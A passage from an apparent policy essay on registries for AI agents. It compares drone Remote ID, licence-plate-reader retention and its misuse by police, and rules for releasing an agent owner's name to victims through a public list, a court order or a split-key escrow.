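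- **The broadcast doesn't name anyone.** Only the FAA could match a serial number to an owner, and only for aviation safety and security. It would have to change its policy on sharing records before police could use them for anything else.

The FAA made that change a year later. The Department of Transportation's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2023) allows the FAA to share registration records with federal, state, local, tribal and foreign agencies that are investigating a possible violation of any law they enforce. DiSCVR, the FAA's lookup tool, has since made such requests faster. The court's third reason is therefore much weaker than it was in 2022.

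The second reason could weaken too. The FAA doesn't collect broadcasts, but it conceded in 2021 that members of the public might build systems to track drone flights and combine the records. A city could also install receivers on its rooftops and keep every broadcast for a year. The records would reveal little about a hobbyist who flies for 94 minutes a month, but they could show where a professional drone photographer worked each day.

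After Brennan's case, a pilot could still go to court if police used Remote ID to follow them continuously or to locate them inside their home, and a defendant could object to such evidence at trial. The court didn't say how it would decide those challenges.

### When cameras remember every plate

Police once had little reason to record a plate unless they had stopped the car or suspected the driver. Plate-reading cameras now record every car that passes. Police in Britain can keep these readings for up to a year, which would add up to about 33 billion. An officer can then look up where a car was months earlier, even if nobody suspected its driver at the time.

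Many US police forces can search licence plate readings from other states through shared camera networks such as Flock Safety's. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's officer searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said the woman's family was worried about her safety. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, used Flock cameras more than 200 times to look for the cars of a former girlfriend and her new partner.

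Closing the registry would not have prevented either search. The police chief already knew whose cars they were, so needed only the plate numbers. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act doesn't cover the plate readings, because it applies to the records of state motor vehicle departments, not to sightings of cars on the road.

Deleting readings quickly is more effective. Police in New Hampshire must erase a reading within three minutes unless it leads to an arrest or a citation, or identifies a missing person or a wanted vehicle. They can still catch a stolen car as it passes a camera, but they can't look up where it was last month. They also can't search erased readings to help victims who come forward late, such as a cyclist who wakes up in hospital the next day and remembers part of a plate.

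### What an agent's records could reveal

A plate reading shows that a car was near a clinic, but an AI agent's records may also show what its user asked the clinic. Suppose a woman's agent orders a pregnancy test, looks up abortion laws, messages a friend in another state and books a bus there, all in one week. Each company sees only the action it handled. If the agent gives them all the same identifier, anyone who obtains their logs can link the four actions without knowing her name.

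Pairwise identifiers would make this harder, since each company would see a different number. But the companies could still match their records of her by card, phone number or delivery address, much as researchers matched aircraft that had kept their call signs. The aircraft simulation also suggests that numbers that change will protect users poorly until many people have them.

If shops check agents with the registry before accepting orders, as Hadfield and colleagues propose, the registry could record which shops each agent dealt with and when. A motor vehicle department, by contrast, isn't notified when a witness reads a plate. To avoid creating a record of these dealings, the registry could give each agent a signed statement that shops can check without contacting the registry, as the DRIP protocol does for drones. But a shop might then keep accepting a cancelled registration until the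 statement expired.

A victim usually needs only the principal's name to start a claim. The history of what the agent did for its user is far more sensitive, and most of it will be unrelated to the harm. A registry should therefore be able to release the name without holding the history, and anyone who wants the deployer's logs should have to request them separately.

### Three rules for releasing a name

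Suppose an agent publishes a false accusation that gets a teacher fired, and the post carries the agent's identifier. With a public registry, the teacher can find the owner in a minute. If the registry requires a legal order, the teacher may have to hire a lawyer, sue an unnamed defendant and persuade a judge to order disclosure. With escrow, a neutral third party holds the owner's name and releases it when certain conditions are met. It might accept the signed post and a sworn statement from the teacher, and give the owner two weeks to object.

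| Rule | The victim | The police | An abusive state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Gets the name at once, for free | Get any name without giving a reason | Can copy the whole list, including its critics |
| Legal order | Gets the name if a judge agrees and the victim can pay for the case | Need a judge's approval, which can be slow in an emergency | Gets whatever its courts will sign |
| Escrow | Gets the name once the conditions are met, perhaps without a lawsuit | Follow the same conditions, perhaps with a faster route for emergencies | Gets little if the third party is abroad and refuses, but everything if it controls the third party |

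A public registry could also discourage people from registering. In a survey that the Consumer Technology Association submitted to the FAA, 90% of drone owners were uncomfortable with publicly sharing Remote ID information such as the pilot's location, and nearly 40% said they would be less likely to buy a drone if they had to share it. The association represents companies that sell electronics, so it had reason to stress lost sales. Still, such reluctance would matter more for AI agents if registration were voluntary, as Estonia plans, because people who disliked a public registry could choose not to register.

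Escrow is safer if no single organisation can release a name. The registry could encrypt each name and split the key between two custodians in different countries. If the key is 7315, for example, the registry picks a random four-digit number, such as 2908, for one custodian and gives the other the difference, 4407. Adding the two numbers recovers the key. (If the difference is negative, the registry adds 10,000, and the custodians later keep only the last four digits of the sum.) Either number alone leaves every four-digit key equally likely, so a thief or a government would have to get both.

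The same arrangement also protects wrongdoers, because a custodian that can refuse an abusive government can also refuse an honest court trying to help a fraud victim. Whoever sets up an escrow scheme has to decide which courts the custodians will obey, and no technical design can settle that. The split also fails if one custodian loses its half of the key or goes out of business, unless someone holds a backup.

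The best arrangement probably depends on the kind of principal. Companies and public bodies that use agents to deal with the public should appear in an open registry, because people have good reason to examine what these organisations do and the owner is often not a private individual. Deportation flights show what can happen when a government uses a privacy scheme meant for private owners. Private individuals' names should be held in escrow and released only for a short list of reasons, similar to the list for driver records. One reason would be that a victim is preparing a claim, so the teacher would not need a court order first.

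Some people would still lie about their reasons, so individuals should be able to see who has looked them up. One commenter on the Remote ID rule suggested a log of everyone who checked a pilot's location. That wouldn't work for a radio broadcast, which anyone nearby can receive without leaving a trace, but it would work for a registry that has to answer each request. Estonians can already see online which public bodies have viewed some of their personal data. Police would sometimes need to delay this disclosure to avoid warning a suspect, and a court could limit the delay.
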